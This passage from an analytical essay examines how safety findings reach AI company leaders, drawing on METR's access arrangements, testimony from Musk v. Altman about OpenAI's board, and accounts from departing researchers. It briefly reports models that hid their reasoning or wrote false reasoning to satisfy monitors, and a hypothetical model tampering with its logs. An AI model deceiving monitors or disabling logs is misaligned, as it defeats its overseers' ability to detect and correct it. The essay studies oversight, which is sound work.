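If each person who knows about a project has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it within a year, there is about a 4.9% chance that at least one of 50 people will. Adding five safety reviewers raises this to about 5.4%, while telling all 1,000 employees raises it to about 63%. The reviewers could see a list of every project, with its purpose and launch date, and decide which ones to examine. A reviewer who saw that a project affected the researcher's monitor could tell the project's leader, so the researcher would no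 longer have to ask about a project she had never heard of.

Anthropic made a similar arrangement with the outside evaluator METR in October 2026. It gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic is developing three levels of access.

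| Level | What evaluators can examine | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow questions, such as one chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Their findings without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions and they can publicly question them |
| Third, used by METR | Roughly what an employee can see | Much the same as at the second level |

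Even METR can't see customers' data, legally privileged information or a model's architecture (its internal design). The last exclusion matters because a model's design can affect whether it writes out its reasoning. Balesni and his colleagues had warned about this at OpenAI. An evaluator who can't see the design might discover such a problem only by testing the finished model. A person familiar with earlier dealings between evaluators and the companies told Reuters that the two sides often disagreed about information that was both a trade secret and relevant to risk.

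Reviewers can also learn more than they are free to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster.

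Earlier that year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The difference doesn't prove that Anthropic became more secretive, because the later assessment covered a subject closer to its trade secrets. Redactions also matter less inside a company. If Anthropic's directors read the full evidence, the cleared reviewers have informed the people who decide, even though the public has to take much of the assessment on trust.

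### Telling security from convenience

Leaders can truthfully give security as the reason for a rule and still be glad that it lets them avoid an argument. Their motives are hard to observe, but how they write and enforce the rule is evidence of them.

| What to check | Suggests security | Suggests avoiding an argument |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the plan | Few people in any department | Many strategy staff, but no safety staff |
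| What the rule covers | Weights, code and designs | Also the reasons for decisions already made |
| When staff learn the plan | While they can still object, under a duty of secrecy | Only after the board has voted |
| Who else may see the information | The board and cleared reviewers | Nobody who could overrule the leaders |
| How the company punishes breaches | The same for critics and supporters | More harshly for critics |

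No single row is enough to show why safety staff weren't told. A small company might have no safety employee with the right clearance, and an urgent threat might leave no time to consult anyone. But if the invented company told 40 strategy staff about 12 May and none of its five safety reviewers, fear of leaks would be a poor explanation.

The last row is the most relevant to the October dismissals. Suppose investigators had found the same breach on ten phones, four of them belonging to public critics. If the company then dismissed three of the ten without regard to their views, the chance that all three were critics would be one in 30. But critics might talk to outside safety groups more often than their colleagues do, and so have more chances to break the rules. A fair comparison would need the records of employees with similar outside contacts who broke the same rules, including those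 who kept their jobs.

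## Testimony and records on what OpenAI's board was told

Outsiders can partly check accounts of the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 against private messages, internal documents and depositions (sworn interviews before trial). These records come from Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit filed against OpenAI in 2024 by Elon Musk, a co-founder who later started a rival company. Outsiders can't yet check the two accounts of the October 2026 dismissals against the messages behind them.

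### The dismissal and its reversal

In 2023 OpenAI was a non-profit whose board oversaw the business that sold its models. Three of the six directors ran the company: Altman as chief executive, Greg Brockman as president and Ilya Sutskever as chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were independent directors who did not work at the company.

On 16 November, Sutskever and the independent directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to the reporter Field (2026) in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed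 too. On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats.

The letter is weak evidence about whether Altman had been candid with the board, because employees were about to get a chance to sell shares and the directors had explained almost nothing to them. Toner later testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her own conversations with directors had contributed to the decision. Many employees therefore chose a side without knowing that Murati, the first person to sign the letter, had supplied much of the evidence against Altman.

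### What directors say Altman kept from them

Toner gave her fullest public account on a podcast in May 2024, not under oath. She said the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" in November 2022. McCauley later told the court that Altman had not informed the board of the decision to launch it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. A third former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. Zilis has children with Musk, but her account agrees with those of two directors who have no such tie.

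OpenAI's executives may have not told the board about ChatGPT because they thought the launch too minor, rather than because they meant to deceive it. The company released ChatGPT as a free "research preview" built on a type of model it already sold. NASA's managers made a similar judgement when they treated the O-rings as an issue to handle at their own level.

Toner's other main charge is harder to explain that way. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* includes a transcript in which she said Altman had several times given directors "inaccurate information" about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not know how well those processes worked. Toner said she couldn't share all her examples, and outsiders can't check the statements against the facts without knowing which ones she meant.

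She also said that Altman did not tell the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, even though he had presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. At the trial in 2026, he confirmed a separate, indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, a start-up investor he used to run, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Both interests affect how much a board would trust his word, though neither is a safety matter.

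The last breach came in October 2023, after Toner published a paper that implied some criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety. TechCrunch reports that Altman misled another director by claiming that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. Sutskever testified that he thought it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish the paper, and that he had at one point supported asking Toner to leave. Weeks later, he voted with Toner to remove Altman as CEO.

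McCauley told the court that the board oversaw the business mainly through the information it received, and that directors did not trust this information enough to make informed decisions. Toner made a similar point when she rejected rumours that a technical breakthrough had frightened the board. Fortune (2024) reported that she blamed a gradual loss of trust as Altman took key decisions without telling directors first.

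### Two disputes over the joint safety board

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), to review models before release. It was separate from the board of directors, and two disputes concern whether the companies used it when they should have.

In the first, Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the DSB. Questions in Sutskever's deposition suggest that the model was GPT-4 Turbo. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had been OpenAI's top lawyer, and found that his account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she sent the model through the DSB anyway. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she replied "No" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

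Murati heard both Altman's and Kwon's accounts, so her testimony is good evidence that they differed, but weaker evidence of why. Altman might have misunderstood Kwon, or Kwon might have given two people slightly different answers. In either case, the review took place because Murati was senior enough to call the lawyer herself. The hypothetical researcher whose team lead told her that the lawyers had waived a test would probably have believed him.

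The second dispute concerns a release in India. Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI's AGI readiness team in 2021 and left in 2024 after the company disbanded it, testified that Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine there before the DSB had evaluated it. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she objected because she thought OpenAI needed to set "strong precedents" before its technology became more powerful. Vaughan's concept of normalisation of deviance reflects the same concern.

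TechCrunch lists the release in India among the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman. Campbell's testimony, as TechCrunch reports it, does not establish who at OpenAI knew of the release beforehand or how the directors learned of it. If Microsoft acted without telling anyone at OpenAI, the fault lay in the arrangement between the two companies, but if Altman knew and did not tell the board, his silence belongs with the directors' other complaints.

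### How Sutskever's memorandum reached the directors

Sutskever described the memorandum in a deposition on 1 October 2025. He had been discussing Altman's conduct with the independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever then assembled the 52-page memorandum. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman.

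He sent the memorandum only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, by disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he believed that, if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He also sent the board a second memorandum, which criticized Brockman.

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He said it hadn't seemed feasible until several directors left and most of those remaining were not "obviously friendly" with Altman. Although he was a co-founder with a vote on the board, he waited because he didn't expect to succeed, much like the students who stopped paying to send ideas to a superior who would not pass them on.

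Sutskever bypassed the chief executive, who had the most reason to suppress the memorandum. But much of its content was secondhand, and lawyers for Musk and OpenAI established where he got it.

| Subject in the memorandum | Where Sutskever got it | Whom he did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Why Altman had left Y Combinator | Murati, who described a talk with another executive, Brad Lightcap | Lightcap |
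| What Altman told Murati about Kwon's view of the DSB | Murati, with screenshots | Kwon |
| How Altman treated Murati after she criticised him | Murati's material; Diane Yoon had attended some of the meetings | Yoon |
| What Altman told Sutskever and the researcher Jakub Pachocki about running the company | Partly his own experience | — |

The claim about Y Combinator passed from Lightcap to Murati to Sutskever before it reached the directors. Asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, Sutskever said that it hadn't occurred to him and that he had fully believed Murati. He admitted that he had thought he knew Altman's position on the DSB but "knew it through secondhand knowledge". He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. He said he had since learned no facts that changed his view, but had learned to treat such reports as "an invitation for further investigation".

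The memorandum suggested that directors talk to certain people, including the executives Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. Sutskever didn't know whether the directors had done so. Every extra interview raised the chance that Altman would hear of the discussions, so the secrecy that allowed the memorandum to reach them also made it harder to check. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

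### What the 2026 trial added

The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever repeated his main claims in person on 11 May and said he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board. A version of the Reuters story on the website of radio station 97.9 WEVE adds that he thought Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including creating safe AGI. According to Fortune (2026), Toner testified by video that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause. She said the pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, and that Sutskever's approach to her was a starting point.

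Murati agreed that Altman had not always been candid with her, but described her complaints as "completely management related". She also blamed the directors, saying that they had not followed a process people could trust and that their handling caused "complete and utter chaos", according to Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*. In June 2026 she told a Bloomberg conference that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring Altman back, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). She could believe without contradiction that Altman had misled her and that the company would collapse without him.

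One exhibit is a document dated 30 September 2022, long before the crisis, that she apparently shared with Altman directly. In it, she complained of "constant panic" and shifting priorities. She wrote that Altman often told her both that some team was failing and that he didn't know what was going on and might be wrong. She asked him to come to her for information and to hold detailed reviews until he understood the situation.

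This is rare written evidence of a senior executive telling a chief executive that he was poorly informed, but her remedy would have left him dependent on her account. She felt that his habit of going around her undermined her, while Downs recommended that leaders occasionally bypass layers of management. Perhaps both were right, since a leader can question junior staff without giving them new priorities.

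The trial produced less evidence about safety employees. Campbell testified that people at OpenAI commonly talked about AGI and safety when she joined, and that OpenAI later became more like a product company. Under cross-examination she accepted that building AGI probably required a great deal of money, and that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI handled safety better than Musk's company, xAI. Miller (2026) reports in *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* that other witnesses denied OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments. One of them, OpenAI's "chief futurist", Joshua Achiam, recalled questioning Musk's commitment to safety in front of the whole company. Musk called him a "jackass". Achiam was able to speak up, but any colleague watching would have learned that a challenge could draw a public insult.

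An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Those claims concerned whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman was candid with his directors in 2023.

### OpenAI's answer and the WilmerHale review

Altman has said little in public about the directors' specific charges. When The Verge asked him why the board had lost trust in him, he said that would be "a better question for them". In March 2024 he said he could have handled a dispute with one director "with more grace and care", according to Techlife News' *OPENAI HAS FULL CONFIDENCE IN CEO SAM ALTMAN AFTER INVESTIGATION* (2024). OpenAI responded to Toner's podcast by saying it was "disappointed" that she continued to revisit the issues, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly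 learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*.

The company relies mainly on an outside review. In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings:

- A breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman had led to his dismissal. Concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances had not.
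- The directors' public statement had accurately described their decision and their reasons.
- They had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond.
- They had the right to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

OpenAI did not publish the report itself, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, nor the interviews or the documents. The public summary gives only an overall judgement, with no finding on whether Altman told the board about ChatGPT, whether he misdescribed the safety processes, or what he said to Murati about the DSB. WilmerHale may have reached conclusions on all of these and given them to the committee.

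The directors had said that Altman was not consistently candid, and WilmerHale found that this accurately described why they acted. That finding doesn't establish whether Altman was candid, because the directors could have been sincere but wrong. WilmerHale also found that safety concerns did not cause the dismissal. Altman could still have given inaccurate accounts of safety processes, since directors may distrust what they hear about safety without thinking any particular product is dangerous. When the summary of its findings came out, Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

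By March 2024, D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who dismissed Altman still on the board. Bret Taylor had become chair, Altman had regained his seat, and three directors with experience of running or advising large organisations had joined. OpenAI also tightened its policy on conflicts of interest, added committees and created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. In 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the non-profit kept the power to appoint and remove that company's directors. The directors now have a safety committee that can demand reports. They can still dismiss a chief executive, though the reversal of Altman's dismissal may make them more reluctant to do so.

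### How much weight the testimony can bear

Witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution, so their testimony deserves more weight than a podcast or an anonymous quotation. That risk best deters lies about checkable facts, such as whether Murati spoke to Kwon. It is less of a safeguard for judgements such as "a consistent pattern of lying", which a witness can sincerely believe after mistaking misunderstandings for lies.

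Almost everyone who testified had something at stake. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats, and Murati runs a competitor. Achiam acknowledged that his OpenAI shares were worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI, which had grown since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. Both gave him reason to be kind to Altman, which makes his criticism somewhat more credible, although he now runs a rival company too.

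Counting witnesses can also overstate the evidence, because several of them depended on Murati. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a witness with direct knowledge is right four times in five. One such witness raises the chance that the claim is true to 80%, and a second who agrees independently raises it to about 94%. If the second is only repeating the first, it stays at 80%. Sutskever's account of the DSB adds almost nothing to what Murati said. Each director, however, could testify firsthand that they had not heard from Altman about ChatGPT, so their agreement is stronger evidence.

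The two sides' lawyers chose what the jury saw. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. OpenAI played parts of Murati's and McCauley's depositions to show that its leaders believed they needed huge investments. Neither side had much reason to look for ordinary test reports that researchers passed to executives without incident. The judge also told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026). The exhibits are therefore weak evidence of how often people at OpenAI failed to pass on safety findings.

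### Which link failed

The directors' complaints are about the last hand-off in the chain, from chief executive to board. The rest of the evidence concerns other links.

| Event | Who would have informed whom | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of ChatGPT | Chief executive, to board | Three former directors say he did not |
| State of the safety processes | Chief executive, to board | Toner says he was inaccurate; no public examples |
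| Need for a DSB review | Chief executive, to chief technology officer | Murati heard two conflicting accounts |
| GPT-4 in India | Microsoft, to the DSB | Campbell says release came before review |
| Complaints about management in 2022 | Chief technology officer, to chief executive | A dated document, which apparently reached him |

None of these cases involves a safety researcher's finding that failed to reach an executive or was altered on the way. The evidence is reasonably strong that OpenAI's directors lacked information they wanted in 2022 and 2023, but it shows almost nothing about whether Altman lacked information his safety staff had.

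The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Many employees must have known in November 2022 that ChatGPT was about to launch, and any of them could have told a director. They had no reason to, because they would have assumed the board already knew. An anonymous hotline would not have changed that. A hotline helps when an employee knows that something has gone wrong, but employees rarely know what a chief executive has told the board. A rule that no release goes ahead until directors confirm in writing that they know about it could keep them informed more reliably.

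## What current and former staff report

Few safety researchers testified in Musk v. Altman. The public knows about their experience mostly from resignation posts, interviews and open letters, where people choose what to disclose and nobody cross-examines them. A complaint that leaders ignore safety can also be too vague to show what went wrong.

### Computing power and trust at OpenAI in 2024

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever jointly led OpenAI's superalignment team until both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had increasingly "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He was complaining more about priorities than about information. Sutskever was also OpenAI's chief scientist, so the company's leaders probably knew what the team wanted and preferred to use the computing power elsewhere.

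The struggle for computing power led to a dispute over a public promise. In July 2023, OpenAI announced that it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to making superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) act as intended. OpenAI called its new superalignment team its main bet but expected many other teams to contribute. Critics later said the team got neither its share nor a schedule for receiving it. When US senators asked about the promise in 2024, OpenAI replied that it was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". The announcement did not reserve the computing power for one team, which partly supports this reply. But the announcement was about superintelligence, and the reply could also cover work on making current products safe.

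The size of the promise was easy to misunderstand too. If a company had secured 100,000 processor-years by July 2023, a fifth of that would be 20,000, or 5,000 a year for four years. If it then used 500,000 processor-years in the fourth year, it could keep its promise by giving safety 1% of that year's total. A researcher who expected a fifth of all the company's computing would feel cheated, but an executive could point to the original wording. Leaders could have avoided much of the quarrel by telling the team in 2023 how many processors it would get and when, which critics say they never did.

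Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022, had lost trust in its leaders by the time he quit in April 2024. He told Goldman that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety were left, and made several separate complaints.

| Kokotajlo's complaint | What it bears on |
|---|---|
| The company was marginalising people who focused on AGI safety | Whether staff have a say |
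| Altman and Brockman had been "consolidating power" since Altman's return | Whether staff have a say |
| Communications and lobbying staff had more influence over which research on risks OpenAI published | What outsiders learn, rather than what leaders learn |
| Incentives led people to conclude that their company should win the race to AGI | Whether leaders know the risk and accept it |

He did not claim that test results had failed to reach Altman. He acknowledged that he had no access to what was happening behind the scenes, so his remark about power was an impression. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about risks was crucial.

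Goldman also noted that prominent researchers, including Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, considered such fears overblown. An executive who had read every safety report and agreed with LeCun might have seemed as out of touch to Kokotajlo as one who had read none.

### Leaders who understand the danger and race anyway

Barrett (2026) reports in *AI safety shake-up* that several researchers who built safeguards at leading AI companies publicly left their jobs within a week in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma's letter on leaving Anthropic that month gave few specifics. Readers can't tell from it whether leaders had missed a finding, hidden a plan or overruled him.

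Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him as saying that neither company was acting responsibly. In posts translated in Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes, but the company was caught in a race. By his account, they believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves despite the risk.

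His remark about OpenAI comes closer to describing an information problem, although people can hear a warning many times without absorbing it. He was also talking about many people at the company, not its executives in particular. In the same posts, he wrote that executives and leading researchers who sounded measured in public had expressed fear to him in private.

His account of Anthropic points to incentives. In an interview for WYSO's *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026), he compared the companies' reasoning to the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings*. A company sees a rival about to seize the ring, believes that neither it nor any politician can stop the rival, and decides to get there first and use the ring safely. A leader who reasons this way already accepts that the technology is dangerous, so he might not slow down after a more alarming test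 result, and could even decide that beating a careless competitor was more urgent.

Coxon's preferred remedy, coordination among the companies, fits this diagnosis. He thought the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements on the pace of development more feasible. If he had thought managers were blocking reports, he would more likely have asked for a direct line to the board.

Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried about what would come next, as Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He told her that if you're under pressure to race, "you have to cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing the models. Such pressure could eventually leave decision-makers with less information too, because nobody can report the results of tests that the company skipped.

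He thought there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. If he is right, Anthropic's leaders may understand their own models well but misjudge their rivals. Anthropic's safety staff could do little to correct this, since they don't know what the rivals are doing either.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models act as intended, replied publicly that "Jacob is correct here". Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Stanciuc quotes him as adding that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has clearly heard the general warning. He said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

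But a leader could know all this without hearing from any of his own testers. Hubinger's figure is close to one from a 2022 survey, according to Fortune (2026). The typical machine learning researcher in that survey put the chance of a catastrophe from humanity losing control of advanced AI at 10%. Amodei's agreement with Coxon therefore reveals little about whether he hears about particular results, such as a model switching off its logs.

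Coxon was not on the safety staff. He rejects the label "whistleblower" because he thinks he only said in public what researchers say in private, and he revealed no company secrets. His account is useful evidence of what people at the two companies believed, but he didn't claim to have followed a safety finding up the hierarchy.

### Executives who seem out of touch

The most direct recent claim that leaders misjudge the risk comes from Mills's November story, also published as *AI employees sound alarm*, in which "multiple" employees said executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks. "Multiple" could mean a few of her sources or most of them. More than two dozen sources described internal debates about unreleased models that staff had found difficult, if not impossible, to control in tests. The most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of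 it to satisfy monitors.

Employees also told her they feared executives would choose profits over safety. That is a separate accusation, since better information might not change the decision of an executive who knowingly chose profit.

The insiders also disagreed with one another. Some thought researchers could solve the problem of control, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. An executive who listened to the optimists would seem out of touch to the others, even if nobody had withheld information.

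OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company's responsibility starts in training. Altman had publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. He and Amodei must therefore know the argument for caution, but either could still underestimate how badly the newest models behave. The employees' claim would be much stronger if they had identified a specific result that an executive got wrong.

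### A draft law and the staff who could not object

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a case that looks more like shielding. He says Anthropic quietly circulated a draft federal bill on AI. The draft would have let the federal government halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to one court in Washington. Any order would have expired after 45 days. The draft would also have barred states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents.

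Wiblin thinks the bill would make it too hard to stop a dangerous project. He also objects that Anthropic promoted it privately, which made it very hard for insiders or outsiders to oppose it. Safety staff who learned of the draft only when it leaked had no say in the plan. It is unclear how many employees were in that position, and some safety staff may have helped write the bill.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs defended the draft. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, and attributed this to communication. Anthropic also said it would rewrite the provisions that limited the states. Wiblin urges employees to keep up the pressure because he thinks Anthropic may still change its position. But a proposal the company has already defended in public is harder to change than a first draft.

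### Researchers who challenge their leaders

In other accounts, executives hear a great deal from their staff. *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, Isaac and Conger's article in The Irish Times, draws on interviews with a dozen employees. Six said that workers urged top executives to pause development after Coxon resigned. Nine said that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had met after the Hugging Face attack to discuss what to do. In a group chat seen by The New York Times, an Anthropic employee wrote that Coxon's warning was "what we've all been saying".

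Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published an essay calling for slower improvement of AI models. The staff's arguments alone may not have prompted it, because staff say they had been making them for some time, and only the public attention was new that week. Amodei may also have been writing the 3,800-word essay before Coxon resigned.

Curi describes employees as more influential. She reports that any deal the companies strike with the government or one another will have to satisfy their top scientists, and that researchers complicated Anthropic's attempt to reach an agreement with the Pentagon. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. This complaint is more persuasive than a researcher's own boast, because people who dislike the researchers' influence have little reason to flatter them. The source might still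 have blamed the researchers for decisions that Altman wanted to make anyway. A White House official, however, described OpenAI as an incredible partner.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 shows how widely staff shared these concerns. More than 1,100 people had signed when Business Today published *AI creators ask for slowdown*, and Fortune later counted more than 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba both signed.

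Amodei's signature is good evidence that concern about the pace of development had reached the top of at least one company. It is weaker evidence that staff can change a leader's mind, because he was asking for the same thing as his employees. The signatories also addressed the government rather than their employers, so an executive could sign without delaying a launch or giving his safety team more computing power.

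### Influence that comes from being hard to replace

An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. If so, the best researchers have leverage over how companies approach safety and regulation, even if they do not work on safety themselves.

In the invented company, the researcher who found the log tampering and a colleague who trains models might both bring the warning to the chief executive. The colleague has offers from three rivals, and losing him or her could delay the next model by months, while the launch might go more smoothly if the researcher left. The chief executive therefore has a commercial reason to take the warning more seriously from the colleague, even though the researcher knows far more about the tampering.

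Some people combine both kinds of influence, and Hubinger's public reply to Coxon suggests that a senior safety researcher can speak very frankly and keep the job. But most of the pressure Curi describes concerns public policy. Her examples include state laws, a political donation and the Pentagon, but no case in which researchers delayed a launch because of a test result. Researchers could influence their company's position on all of these issues without knowing when it planned to release its next model.

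Less prominent staff may be able to gain some of this leverage by acting together. In September, the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers collectively hold companies to their safety commitments. If researchers with scarce skills joined and continued to care about the same things, a company would find it harder to ignore a junior tester.

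### Working quietly or objecting openly

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argues in *Ten people on the inside* (2025) that safety staff might also reduce risk without much influence over their leaders. He imagines a company in a great hurry that only claims to take AI risk seriously, where just ten employees are seriously worried that its models could escape control. The company keeps them because letting them work is easier than firing them, so anything they build must use few resources and not get in anyone's way.

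Within those limits, Shlegeris thinks the ten could collect evidence of danger, install safeguards and study how to make models trustworthy. Researchers outside the company could help by designing methods that need few resources. At the invented company, ten such employees might build a second logging program that the model could not reach. They could do this without winning an argument over the launch date or even knowing the date.

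A reader with experience at Google objected that almost anything useful would disrupt other people's work. The reader's one possible exception was reviewing records of how the company had used its own models. The reader also expected the group to get less than the 3% of the company's computing power that Shlegeris sometimes imagines. Ten people among 1,000 researchers would get 1% if the company shared it equally, but the reader guessed 0.3%, because a company would expect less benefit from their work than from other research. The reader thought even 0.3% would be enough for some useful safety work.

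Another reader worried that companies would stop information from moving between teams, so the ten would not know which risky projects to examine. The reader with experience at Google replied that companies don't have to do this deliberately, because information flows badly by default in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people. This reader would bet that most employees of Anthropic and OpenAI would agree. The claim is close to Vaughan's structural secrecy, but a bet about what employees would say is much weaker evidence than their own answers.

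Wiblin wants staff to object loudly, and sometimes to quit and speak in public. He thinks such pressure has achieved a remarkable amount for so little effort. Many people in the companies want to do the right thing, and the companies fear that employees will decide they work for the bad guys and leave. He adds that there often won't be time to wait for governments to act.

Working quietly and objecting openly can interfere with each other. Shlegeris's ten employees keep their jobs by causing little trouble, and one of his readers warned that companies might stop hiring people who worry about AI risk if such people constantly cause problems. Open objection makes more sense for strategic decisions, because a small team that can quietly install a monitor can't change a company's position on a federal bill the same way. Replaceable staff take a bigger risk by objecting openly, as OpenAI's dismissals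 in October may have reminded them.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who resign are likely to be unhappier than those who stay. Kokotajlo's figures imply that about 14 of 30 AGI safety staff had left OpenAI. If all 14 were unhappy with its leaders and the other 16 were content, 47% of the original group were unhappy. Interviews with only the former staff would put that share at 100%, and a survey of only the current staff would put it at 0%. A company's staff survey results can therefore improve because unhappy staff have left.

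A resignation over safety doesn't imply that leaders ignored a warning. Shlegeris has talked to many people who left AI companies they considered too incautious. He says most left mainly because they found the work very unpleasant and thought they could do better research elsewhere. A former OpenAI employee replied that untrustworthy leadership was a significant reason for leaving, but bad safety policies were not. This person suggested that anyone leaving over security should first find out what measures the company had and object to them internally.

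Employees who stay often hold shares, so they have a financial reason to avoid harming the company. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, and told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising its valuation. He still held shares in OpenAI, yet he said its people understood the danger less well than Anthropic's did. His financial interests therefore don't explain the comparison, though he spent much longer at OpenAI and might have known it better.

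Anonymity protects employees but makes their claims hard to check. In 2024, TIME described a report by the research firm Gladstone that relayed private concerns from staff at leading AI companies without naming the people or their employers. One employee complained of a lax approach to safety at an unspecified company. No company could respond to the complaint, and readers could not tell whether it came from a tester who had seen the evidence or a colleague who had heard about it secondhand. AIWI identified sixteen cases in which insiders raised concerns anonymously through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026.

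Named cases have a different bias. They tend to leave out people whose companies fixed the problem, because those people usually have no reason to become public whistleblowers. AIWI found that most of the named whistleblowers it studied had first reported their concerns internally, but this does not show that internal channels generally fail.

No representative survey of safety staff appears to be public. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes the nearest recent substitute, a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing shares. The question covered concerns about accuracy and capability as well as safety, so the 82% would include someone who kept quiet about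 an exaggerated sales claim. "AI workers" is also a much broader group than the safety staff of a few leading companies. The figure is therefore very weak evidence of how often those staff withhold a warning.

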